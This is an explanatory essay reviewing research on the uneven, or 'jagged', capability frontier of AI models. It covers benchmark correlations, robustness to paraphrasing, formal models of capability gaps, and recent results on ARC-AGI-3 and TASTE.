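
Without a reliable check, extra attempts help even less. Sinha and colleagues found that taking a majority vote over several attempts only slightly increased the number of steps a model could execute, and that asking models to verify their own answers did not fully stop earlier mistakes from causing new ones. Some work has no automatic check, so a person has to review each extra attempt. METR's November update included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI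 Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

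## Is the frontier fractal or only uneven?

Failures that recur on the same tasks are easiest to manage when they cover a whole category of tasks. If a company's email model fails on all insurance emails, the company can send those emails to a person. But if the model handles most insurance emails and fails on certain wordings of certain kinds of claim, no simple rule will separate the emails it can handle from those it can't.

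A frontier is uneven if success varies between fields. It is also fractal if success keeps varying at finer levels, from field to skill, problem type and wording, and if stronger models keep the same relative roughness. No published study appears to have measured this for a language model, but the indirect evidence fits a frontier that is only uneven better than a fractal one.

### What a fractal frontier would look like

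A coastline is the standard example of a fractal. In 1967, the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot observed that Great Britain's coast gets longer the more closely one measures it, as Scientific American's *Scientists catalog the ‘fractal dimensions’ of more than 130,000 islands* recounts. A short ruler follows small bays that a long one cuts across. A fractal's measured length keeps growing by the same factor each time the ruler is halved, whereas that of a smooth shape, such as a circle, soon approaches a fixed value.

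For a language model, we can replace the ruler with a series of finer comparisons. These are invented differences in success rate for two models:

| Typical difference in success rate between | Uneven frontier | Fractal frontier |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fields | 16 points | 16 points |
| Skills within a field | 8 points | 8 points |
| Problem types within a skill | 0 points | 4 points |
| Wordings of one problem | 0 points | 2 points |

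The differences shrink in the fractal column too, because success rates can only vary between 0% and 100%, so the differences can't stay equally large at endlessly many levels. The frontier is fractal because they halve at every level without ever reaching zero.

Repeated attempts are the level below wording, but they don't divide the frontier any further. Once the wording is fixed, any remaining variation between attempts is chance.

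The claim also covers what happens as models improve. Suppose a stronger model shrinks every difference in the right-hand column to a tenth of its size, leaving 1.6 points between fields and 0.2 between wordings. Its frontier would be as rough as before in relative terms. If the differences between wordings vanished while those between fields only halved, the frontier would be smoothing out faster at fine scales than at coarse ones.

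Unlike the distance between two points on a coastline, the distance between two tasks has no agreed measure. We therefore can't say how much finer "wording" is than "problem type", or whether differences shrink by a constant factor from one level to the next. For now, researchers can only check whether any difference remains at each level.

Looking jagged is also weak evidence that something is fractal. Scientists measured more than 130,000 islands and found that even coastlines are less fractal than people had thought.

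### Isolated points of competence

Few people call model capabilities "fractal", but some make a similar claim. *A Bear Case*, a 2025 forum essay, argues that competence varies from task to task within a field rather than from field to field. A model can be good at one task and bad at another, even when any person who could do the first could do the second. The essay says that models are competent at "individual points in the problem-space" and their immediate surroundings, and that these points are the problems whose solutions are in the training data.

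This frontier would be very fine-grained but not fractal. Each point has a neighborhood in which the model does well, so zooming in far enough would reveal an area without gaps. The essay relied on impressions of models from early 2025, and it made an exception in case models solved mathematics, where progress has since been rapid.

The Yale Review essay makes the milder claim that being good at one skill often predicts ability at similar skills in people, but not in AI. That would make the frontier uneven across skills, but it leaves open whether the frontier is also uneven within each skill.

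*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) bases its explanation of jaggedness on the fact that training makes a limited number of changes to a model's parameters. If most of the changes serve a few abilities, those abilities improve more than the rest. The paper proves lower bounds on how unequal the gains must be, given how concentrated the changes are. Its examples are broad abilities, such as writing code and long-term planning, so it explains an uneven frontier without implying a fractal one.

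### Fractal data

The word "fractal" is more common in discussions of training data than in discussions of the capability frontier. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (Millidge, 2026) argues that natural data has a fractal kind of structure, with something to learn at every scale, and that scaling laws reflect this structure.

His argument uses a tree. Living things divide into kingdoms, then phyla and eventually species, and each level has many more categories than the one above. Each category is also rarer. What matters is how much a level as a whole helps a model predict the data, compared with the level above it:

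- If each level contributes much less than the one above, a few broad features explain nearly everything, and a larger model has little left to learn.
- If each level contributes much more, nearly all the information is in details too fine for the model to learn, so the data looks like noise.
- If the levels contribute about equally, a larger model always finds more to learn.

Word frequencies illustrate the balanced case. If a word's frequency is proportional to 1 divided by its rank, the words ranked 11 to 100 make up about as much of a text as those ranked 101 to 1,000. The second group has ten times as many words, but each is about a tenth as common.

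In the long-tail calculation, this corresponds to *a* = 0, the heaviest possible tail. With *a* = 1, each tenfold step down the list accounts for a tenth as many cases as the step before. Millidge thinks useful data lies close to the balanced case, slightly on the side where finer levels contribute less.

He points out that the right word frequencies are not enough. A dataset could mix the results of many biased coins, some of which almost never land heads. It might statistically resemble natural text, but a model could quickly learn each coin's bias and would then have nothing more to learn. He argues that natural data avoids this because the world is far more complex than any model and because text comes from many unrelated sources.

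*A Tale of Two Structures* (Alabdulmohsin and Steiner, 2025) gives direct evidence that text has a fractal structure. It describes language as self-similar across scales in the number of bits of information per token. Its measures fell within a narrow range for human writing but varied widely for model-written text.

None of this establishes that *capabilities* are fractal. Millidge's claim is about what remains to be learned from the data, and much of that may not matter for a given task.

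Developers can also change the data. As a rough illustration, Millidge supposes that the first features of advanced mathematics rank around millionth in ordinary web text. If developers add more mathematics, those features move up the ranking and the model learns them sooner. The frontier can therefore be smooth wherever developers have concentrated their efforts, even if the data is fractal.

### A bridge with uneven spans

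The clearest formal account of a frontier that stays jagged as models grow comes from an economist. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, makes four assumptions:

1. Tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together, and the correct answer to each is a number.
2. The correct answers follow a Brownian motion, a random path that is rough at every scale. The difference between two answers has a variance equal to the distance between the tasks.
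3. The model knows the answers at points scattered at random along the line, with an average density of λ.
4. Between two known points, the model estimates the answer by drawing a straight line, which is the best it can do with what it knows.

In a gap of length *X*, the expected squared error at distance *d* from one end is *d*(*X* − *d*)/*X*. It is zero at both ends, rises to *X*/4 in the middle and averages *X*/6.

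The average gap has length 1/λ, but the gap containing a randomly chosen task has an average length of 2/λ, because long gaps take up more of the line. Gans explains this with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 meters. The average span is 5 meters, but a person crossing the bridge covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. If spans longer than 6 meters are unsafe, the 5-meter average makes the bridge look safer than it is.

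If the supports are twice as dense but keep the same pattern, the spans are 1 and 4 meters. Both averages halve, but the longer spans still make up 80% of the distance. In general, the experienced average equals the plain average multiplied by 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the span lengths divided by their mean. For the bridge, CV is 3/5, so the multiplier is 1.36. For points scattered at random, CV is 1 and the multiplier is 2, whatever the density.

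This is Gans's result that jaggedness survives scaling. It follows from assuming that new points land at random, and is not a finding about actual models. If builders instead put all the new supports in the long spans, the unevenness almost disappears:

| Arrangement | Spans in each 10 meters | Average span | Experienced average | Ratio |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original bridge | 2, 8 | 5 m | 6.8 m | 1.36 |
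| Two new supports, same pattern | 1, 4, 1, 4 | 2.5 m | 3.4 m | 1.36 |
| Two new supports in the long span | 2, 2.67, 2.67, 2.67 | 2.5 m | 2.53 m | 1.01 |

Gans calls the evenness of the gaps *regularity* and treats it as a separate goal from density. Adding more of the same data is like placing new supports at random, whereas targeted data puts them in the long spans.

A constant relative spread may also matter less than it seems. Suppose the supports are placed at random, 3 meters apart on average, and a user can accept spans of up to 6 meters. If λ is the average number of supports per meter, the share of the bridge in longer spans is (1 + 6λ)e^(−6λ), or about 41%. Doubling the number of supports per meter cuts this to 9%, and doubling it again cuts it to 0.3%. The spans are still just as uneven relative to their average, but nearly all of them are acceptable.

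Failures disappear this quickly because the supports are equally dense everywhere. Similarly, the error in Hutter's model falls exponentially when all kinds of cases are equally common. Gans notes that real coverage is uneven, which would leave some regions difficult even for a large model.

Whether Gans's frontier is fractal depends on which error we plot. The expected error forms a smooth arch over each gap, with no smaller gaps inside it. The actual error is the difference between a Brownian path and a straight line, so it is rough at every scale, and a boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers would be fractal. But that roughness comes from the second assumption, Brownian motion, which Gans chose because it is the simplest rough path to work with, not because real tasks follow one.

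### Do different models fail on the same questions?

If difficulty alone determined which questions models got wrong, the best model would answer every question that weaker ones could, and combining models would bring no benefit. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested this with 21 models, mostly from 2025. Each model answered every question in 16 benchmarks ten times. They then estimated the accuracy of a perfect selector, which always picks the model most likely to answer the question correctly.

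Across the benchmarks, average accuracy was 82.4% for the best single model and 88.8% for the perfect selector. On GPQA Diamond, the figures were 94% and 99%. Different models therefore fail on different questions, even within the same test.

The rise from 82.4% to 88.8% removes about 36% of errors, but the paper's headline figures make the gain look larger. It reports a 54% cut, which is the average of the percentage cuts on each benchmark. This average gives equal weight to benchmarks that had few errors to begin with, and those had some of the largest cuts. The 82% cut that the paper's title refers to would require ten attempts by every model and a free judge that never makes a mistake. Most of the researchers work at Martian, a company that develops systems for choosing between models.

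Fowler and colleagues also simulated ten models that differed only in their aptitude for 30 broad topics. Choosing the best model for each question improved accuracy there too, and the benefit grew as the questions were spread more evenly across topics. Unevenness between broad topics is therefore enough to produce such gains, even without finer-grained gaps.

The same experiment measured how consistent each model was across repeated attempts at the same question. A model scores 100% if each question always has the same outcome, right or wrong, and 0% if every answer is as likely to be right as wrong. The average was 83%, ranging from 76.3% for GLM-4.6 to 90.2% for GPT-5 mini. More accurate models were not significantly more consistent.

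That can't remain true as accuracy approaches 100%. A model that answers 99% of attempts correctly makes too few errors to vary much, so it must score at least 98% on this measure.

### The same problem in other words

Wording is the finest level at which researchers have many results. In the best-known early work, *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 grade-school problems from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. All 25 models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, which the researchers saw as a sign that models could not truly reason. A later group of models also did worse in *MathRobust-LV* (2025).

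A reanalysis makes the result much less clear. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the original models using a statistical method that accounts for the similarity between the 50 versions of each problem. Only eight models showed a significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported, and this accounted for the change in four of the eight. The researchers also tried four alternative prompts, with differently worded instructions and worked examples, and five of the eight models showed no significant change with any of them.

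A small change may be real without being statistically significant, since 100 problems are too few to detect it. But models ordinarily do worse when the arithmetic is harder, so a drop for that reason doesn't show a gap between equally difficult tasks.

Testing the fractal claim requires measuring how much success varies between versions of the same problem. An average drop doesn't measure this variation, because a model could get worse on half of the new versions and better on the other half with no change in its average.

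*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) comes closer to this. In the worst case, paraphrasing changed whether the answer was correct for 23% of questions, and 47% of paraphrase sets produced conflicting answers. The researchers turned off random sampling, so the differences came from the wording, not chance. Models often succeeded on a paraphrase after failing on the original question, which suggests that they had the ability but did not use it consistently.

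Stronger models seem to vary less. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) expanded 100 GSM8K problems into 4,473 tests. Some reworded the problem, added typos or changed the layout, at several levels of severity. Others added irrelevant sentences, gave conflicting instructions or made the question impossible to answer. The paper tested o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and the small open model Phi-4-mini.

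The stronger models coped well with changes in wording, spelling and layout. GPT-4o mini had trouble with added context that Gemini 2.5 Flash handled easily. But all four models fell below 80% of their usual accuracy when the prompt contained conflicting instructions, and they all tended to calculate an answer to questions with an impossible premise.

The failures that remained in the stronger models were therefore whole kinds of problem, not scattered wordings, as we would expect if a frontier smooths out at the finest scale first. In Humanity's First Exam, errors also clustered in whole families of prompts. But Golsefid's evidence is limited to four older models and grade-school mathematics.

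Harsher changes reveal large differences between models that otherwise look similar. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 transformations to problems from AIME, a high-school mathematics competition. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus. Two open models, Nemotron-7B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, lost 53% and 47%. The transformations included ciphers and reversed text, so they tested decoding as well as problem solving. Few users write that way, but the results show that a strong model can have a large gap where its closest competitors have much smaller ones.

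Grade-school mathematics may be an unusually smooth part of the frontier, because its answers are definite and developers have trained models on it heavily. Judging the quality of other models' answers is a less definite task. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared judging instructions with four rewordings of each. Human reviewers rated the versions highly equivalent, averaging 76 out of 100, but the models' verdicts often changed from one version to the next.

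The researchers looked for a pattern in six kinds of rewording, such as giving the model a role or specifying the format of its answer. None consistently led to higher agreement across models, so a developer can't fix the problem with a simple rule for phrasing instructions.

A model that handles new wording can still fail when the type of problem changes. *ReverseMath* (2026) reverses GSM8K problems by supplying the original answer and asking for something the original problem gave. For example, "Four boxes cost $3 each. What is the total?" could become "Some boxes cost $3 each and $12 in total. How many are there?" Many models that stayed correct on the GSM-Symbolic versions failed on the reversed ones.

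This gap is between closely related types of problem rather than different wordings of the same problem. Some reversed problems may also be harder for people, so part of the gap may be ordinary difficulty.

### Patching a Go program

Developers have tried to close a very specific gap in KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any person. In what is called the cyclic attack, an opponent could lead KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capture it, because the program did not detect that the ring was in danger.

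In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses: training the program on hand-made examples of the attack, repeatedly training a new attacker and then retraining the program against it, and replacing the program's neural network with one of a different design. Some of the defenses worked against known attacks, but none worked against newly trained attackers. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the cyclic attack.

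This is what a fractal frontier would look like up close. Training covered the versions of the weakness in the program's data but left smaller gaps between them. It also shows that targeted data has limits when someone is looking for the cases it missed.

But an attacker can succeed even if gaps are extremely rare. The attacking programs trained to find losing positions, which might make up one in a billion of the positions in ordinary games. The experiment shows that small gaps exist, but not how much of the frontier they take up. Ordinary users of a language model aren't searching for failures, so how often they encounter one depends mostly on how much of the frontier the gaps take up. Tseng and colleagues also didn't test whether the gaps keep the same relative size as Go programs get stronger.

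### How to test the claim

A direct test would give a model problems arranged in levels, such as ten fields, ten skills in each field, ten types of problem for each skill and ten wordings of each type. With ten attempts at each wording, the model would make 100,000 attempts. Researchers could then calculate how much success rates vary at each level. They would need to check that people find the compared problems equally hard, or differences in difficulty would look like gaps in the model's ability.

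They would also need to remove the effect of chance, which makes any frontier look rough at the finest level. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time on every wording. With ten attempts per wording, the measured rates would still have a standard deviation of about 9.5 percentage points. The model might succeed 10 times out of 10 on one wording and 8 out of 10 on another by chance alone.

The remedy is to subtract the variance that chance alone would produce, which is p(1 − p)/n for a success rate *p* and *n* attempts, or 0.009 in this example. If the true success rates of different wordings had a standard deviation of two points, that variation would add only 0.0004. Detecting it would take several thousand wordings with ten attempts each, or fewer wordings with many more attempts each.

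To compare how rough the frontier is in weaker and stronger models, researchers would have to choose between absolute and relative differences in failure rate. Suppose one model fails on 10% of attempts with one wording and 20% with another, and its successor fails on 0.1% and 0.2%. The absolute difference has fallen from ten percentage points to a tenth of a point, so by that measure the frontier has become almost smooth. But the successor is still twice as likely to fail with the second wording, so the frontier is as rough as before in relative terms.

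The fractal claim is about relative roughness, so this successor would not refute it. The claim would be wrong if, after allowing for chance, success rates differed between types of problem but not between wordings of the same problem, because the frontier would then have a smallest level of detail. It would also be wrong if, from one generation of models to the next, the differences between wordings consistently shrank faster than those between fields, even relative to the error rate.

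## Are models becoming more even?

Nobody has traced how a model's success varies at each level, from entire fields down to individual wordings of a question, or how this variation changes between generations. Differences between fields are easier to study, because developers publish scores on dozens of benchmarks for each major model. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, but large gaps between abilities can remain even as they all improve. The few attempts to measure those gaps have produced conflicting results.

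### One number for many benchmarks

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He attributed this pattern to a single variable, the general factor. Researchers can look for a general factor in language models by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test.

A common method is principal component analysis. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The first component is the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. If it accounts for 80% of the variance, one number per model captures most of the differences between models. The second component captures as much of the remaining variance as possible.

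*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied this method to 77 pretrained models from 21 families. The eight benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and several languages. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. The first component was roughly an average of all the scores, while the second gave more weight to mathematics and programming.

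Within each family, a model's position on the first component rose in a straight line with the logarithm of its training compute:

S = θ log C + ν

*S* is the position on the component, *C* is the compute, and θ and ν are constants for the family. Some families gained more capability than others from the same compute. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted how GPT-4 would perform as an agent from its scores on simpler benchmarks. The components therefore also helped predict performance on a kind of task that was not used to calculate them.

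Later studies have also found a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis, a related method, to a much larger group of models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews earlier work, including a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) used a small group of models with complete scores. The research organization Epoch AI analyzed a more varied set of benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

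| Study | Data | Variance explained by one factor |
|---|---|---:|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 models, 8 benchmarks | nearly 80% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| Epoch AI | benchmarks from 2023 or later | about 50% |

These shares depend on the choice of models and tests. Krakauer's five benchmarks all consist of text questions or short programming problems, while Epoch AI's include watching videos, playing games and operating a computer. A single number probably summarizes results less fully when the tests are more varied. Epoch AI also had to estimate many missing scores.

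Even if one factor explains 75% of the variance in models' scores, the typical error in predicting a score from it is still half (√0.25) the standard deviation of scores across models.

A separate Epoch AI analysis found a similar pattern in rankings. The median rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two tests of mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a programming test is therefore almost as informative about its rank on a mathematics test as its rank on another mathematics test would be.

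### Why high correlations don't rule out gaps

A general factor describes differences *between* models, whereas jaggedness is about differences *within* one model. These invented scores show how the two can come apart:

| | Science questions | Visual puzzles | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Older model | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| Newer model | 70% | 20% | 50 points |
| Newest model | 90% | 30% | 60 points |

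The two columns are perfectly correlated, so a single factor explains all of the variance. Yet every model is much worse at visual puzzles than at science questions, and the gap grows with each generation. Researchers usually begin this kind of analysis by rescaling every benchmark to the same average and spread, which hides both the gap and its growth.

The general factor also doesn't show how models differ from people. Most people do well on abstract visual puzzles but would have to guess at graduate-level science questions, while models long had the opposite profile. A weakness that all models share but people don't has little effect on the correlations between models' scores, even though it's what people mean when they call models jagged.

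Benchmark averages hide smaller gaps too. Two models that score 90% may fail on different questions, as Fowler and colleagues found. An average also doesn't show whether a model succeeds every time. The Princeton group found that reliability had improved much more slowly than accuracy.

### How much is just the passage of time?

Newer models tend to be better at everything, which by itself makes scores on different benchmarks rise together. Epoch AI warns that its correlations are higher when a benchmark covers models released many years apart. A model from 2019 will score below one from 2025 on almost any test.

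Krakauer tried to remove this effect by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and keeping only how far each model was above or below the line. A model that was unusually good at one test for its release date still tended to be unusually good at the others. The first component explained 77% of the variance, down from 90%. A shared trend therefore accounts for some of the general factor, but most of it remains.

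He also asked whether the general factor was weakening. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 80% among those released in the next six months and 64% among later ones. Krakauer suggests that models began to specialize once developers trained some of them to reason at length.

The last figure comes from only four models. Random scores for four models on four benchmarks would typically give a first component of about 60%, so we can learn almost nothing from 64%. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor. When he pooled all the models instead, the share stayed above 90% throughout. The drop from 92% to 80% is also weak evidence, because those figures come from eight and seven models. Correlations tend to fall anyway when all the models in a group are similarly strong, because there are fewer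 large differences that show up on every test.

### One ability or many separate efforts?

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it helps with everything. In the "contingent" one, models have many separate abilities, and developers improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would rise together under either explanation.

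If the deep explanation is right, gaps that developers haven't noticed should shrink as models improve at other things, but if the contingent one is right, somebody has to find and close each gap separately. The same disagreement about transfer divided von Werra and Reed over the cost of targeted training.

Epoch AI's second component offers a little evidence for the contingent explanation. Models that scored high on it were good at agent tasks and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". Anthropic's concentration on programming agents had not made its models exceptional at mathematics. But the component was only borderline significant, and the models in the analysis are now old.

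Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They used thousands of open-weight models (models that anyone can download) to estimate a "capability boundary" for each of six benchmarks. The boundary is the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute fall at or below. They then checked whether a boundary fitted to models from one period still held for models released in the next.

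On four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, science and several kinds of reasoning, the boundary barely moved. The share of later models below it was within two percentage points of the expected 98%. On a fifth, which tests instruction following, the boundary moved somewhat early on. On difficult competition mathematics, it kept advancing, so later models did better than earlier ones with the same pretraining compute.

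The difference is especially clear for small models. The researchers estimated the scores that the best models with 13 billion parameters could reach at the beginning and end of their data, which ran from 2022 to 2026:

| Benchmark | Earliest | Latest |
|---|---:|---:|
| MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics) | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro (mostly knowledge) | 15% | 52% |

The small models had almost caught up with the largest in mathematics but were still far behind in knowledge. This is consistent with the long-tail account, in which larger models can store more rare facts. Better training can teach a small model to solve equations, but it can't easily enable the model to store as many facts as a larger one.

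Both of Epoch AI's explanations may therefore be partly right. When Zhang and colleagues reduced their six benchmarks to components, only the first component rose clearly with pretraining compute, which suggests that larger-scale pretraining improves many abilities together. Later training seems more selective, since performance in mathematics improved at a fixed amount of pretraining compute while performance in most other subjects didn't. These results compare existing models, so other differences in how developers built them could explain part of the pattern.

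### The jaggedness index

To find out whether models are becoming more even, researchers have to compare abilities within each model. A score of 90% on one test and 50% on another doesn't establish a gap, because the second test may simply be harder. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind deal with this by measuring every score against people's scores on the same test:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here *x* is the model's score, *μ* is the human average and *σ* is the standard deviation of human scores. A *z* of 2 means that the model is two standard deviations above the average person. They cap *z* at 3 in either direction, so that one extreme result can't dominate. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the model's *z* values across *N* tasks, where *z̄* is their mean:

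J = √((1/N) Σ(z − z̄)²)

They illustrate the index with a mathematics competition, AIME 2025, and a set of visual puzzles, ARC-AGI-1:

| | Mathematics (out of 15) | Visual puzzles | Jaggedness index |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human average | 6.24 | 64.2% | |
| Human standard deviation | 3.5 | 22.8 points | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 41% (z = −1.02) | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 (z = 2.29) | 75% (z = 0.47) | 0.91 |

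With two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two *z* values. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this is half of 3.01, or about 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro improved a little at mathematics and a lot at the puzzles, so the distance shrank to 1.82 and the index fell to 0.91, which makes the newer model more even by this measure.

Morris and colleagues present the example only as an illustration of the method, and it can't show that Gemini became more even in general. Adding one more task could reverse the result. If both models scored two standard deviations below the human average on a third task, the index would rise from 1.70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1.76 for Gemini 3 Pro.

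The maximum scores also affect the index. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already near the maximum in mathematics, so almost any large improvement had to come from the puzzles. A perfect score gives a *z* of 2.50 in mathematics and 1.57 on the puzzles, so a model that answered everything correctly on both tests would have an index of about 0.47 and still count as slightly jagged.

The result also depends on which people the models are compared with. People who take AIME are unusually good at mathematics, so a model would be much further above the average adult than above them. Using ordinary adults for both tests would make both Gemini models look more jagged.

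### Unevenness on 18 scales

The ADeLe scales cover many more abilities. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) had a language model follow written instructions to rate 16,108 benchmark questions on 18 kinds of demand, from level 0 to level 5 and above. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves.

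A question can require a lot of one ability and none of another. In a classic psychological test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the person being tested has to say where Sally will look for it. This question may be level 4 on a scale for understanding other minds but level 0 on a scale for quantitative reasoning.

The researchers then estimated each model's ability on every scale from how its success rate fell as the demand on that scale rose. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands on those scales are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is too low, and its high ability on the third doesn't compensate.

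Gavin Leech used these estimates in his essay *AI in 2025* to check whether models were becoming more jagged. For each model, he calculated the standard deviation of its abilities, so a higher number means a more uneven model. He also counted how many abilities had fallen since the previous model in the series:

| | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | o1 | o3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard deviation of abilities | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
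| Abilities that fell | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |

By this measure, OpenAI's models became more uneven. Leech interprets level *L* as the ability that one person in 10^L has, so each level is ten times rarer than the one below. On that reading, the rarity of a typical ability differed from the model's average by a factor of about three for GPT-3 and about eight for o3. The 11% for o3 is two of the 18 scales.

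Most of the increase came between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The later rise from 0.83 to 0.89 is small, and Leech gives no margin of error. Part of the early increase may come from the scales. Because they start at zero, a model that can do almost nothing has all its abilities near the bottom and looks even. If a model's two abilities rise from levels 1 and 2 to levels 2 and 4, their standard deviation doubles from 0.5 to 1, even though one ability is still twice the other.

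Leech's chart is still better evidence of a trend than the Gemini example, because it covers 18 scales instead of two tasks. The results don't necessarily conflict, since they concern different models and abilities. But neither covers models released after 2025, so they can't show whether the latest models are more even than earlier ones.

Work by Zhou and colleagues suggests that the spread might grow because a new method can raise some abilities and leave others nearly unchanged. In their study, knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while training models to reason step by step particularly improved logic, mathematics and, more surprisingly, social understanding. Zhang and colleagues found a similar split between mathematics and knowledge in a different set of models.

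### A gap that closed and one that didn't

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score on a test that every leading model had failed in March, but it did worse than guessing on another test that same month.

The first was ARC-AGI-3, in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) introduced the benchmark in *ARC-AGI-3*, people could solve all of the environments, while leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

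A gap this wide can therefore close in less than a year. The two November scores also show that the software around a model can account for much of an apparent gap. It isn't clear from them how much of the improvement came from general progress and how much from work on this kind of test. If most of it came from general progress, other neglected gaps should be closing too.

The second test, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), asks models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' judgments 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, Sarah Wang (2026) reran the test on three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

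The sample is too small to show that newer models are worse judges. With 92 pairs, the standard error is about five percentage points, so the earlier 60% was only about two standard errors above guessing. Still, a model that judged proposals as well as people do would almost never score near 50%. The newer models do far better than their predecessors on many other tests, but they showed no comparable improvement here.

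Epoch AI proposed distinguishing between its deep and contingent explanations by finding an unusual benchmark that developers had not trained for and checking whether scores on it rose with general capability. TASTE resembles such a test, and its scores apparently didn't rise with general capability, which supports the contingent explanation. Epoch AI also noted that benchmarks where top models do badly attract more attention. One striking failure may therefore be weak evidence of how many other abilities have lagged.

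Developers can train for ARC-AGI-3 more easily than for TASTE, because a program can score a game, while it may take years to find out which of two research proposals was better.

### Why unevenness may last

In an October 2025 talk, Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gave four reasons to expect unevenness to continue. One is that some answers are hard to check. Another is that some work depends on information that is hard to put into a prompt. A codebase is already text, so a developer can give it to a model directly. Toner contrasts this with the work of a colleague who manages grants at Georgetown, who has to use several awkward websites, know which instructions are out of date, and maintain relationships with the people who can approve an exception.

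Her third reason is that some settings are adversarial. When a scientist uses AI in a laboratory, everyone involved wants it to succeed. A customer service agent may face people trying to trick it, and a military system certainly will. Attackers look for weak spots that ordinary users rarely encounter, as they did with KataGo, so the same model can be dependable in one setting and unsafe in another.

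The last reason is that work that might count as purely cognitive can depend on experience of the physical world. Toner describes her husband's chemistry research, which involves building parts, finding out why they don't quite work and building new ones. An experienced colleague could advise him over a video call, but that advice would draw on decades of hands-on experience that a model lacks.

Only some of these reasons concern a model's abilities. Missing context would limit even a model that was equally good at every task, just as no model could tell which of two orders a customer wanted to cancel without more information. Such a model would still be more useful to a programmer than to a grants manager. Better access to records could reduce the unevenness that users experience without any change to the model.

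Others expect the gaps to disappear once AI can do AI research, because it could then work on its own weaknesses. Toner doesn't rule this out, and she accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all tasks, but she argues that the order in which abilities arrive will matter a great deal in the meantime. A system that automated research would still need a way to tell whether it had improved at tasks with no automatic check.

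Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, argues that the gap between models' best and worst performance is growing, because their best results keep improving while every model still makes basic mistakes somewhere. He gives no data for this. The gap is also a poor measure of a trend, since it depends on the single worst result anyone has found and can only widen as people test more tasks.

Coey's more useful point is that gaps cost less when people can divide up the work. Suppose a job has three parts, and the whole job succeeds only if every part does. With these invented success rates, the model is worse than a person at the job as a whole but valuable for two-thirds of it:

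| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Whole job |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Person | 90% | 90% | 90% | 73% |
| Model | 99% | 99% | 30% | 29% |
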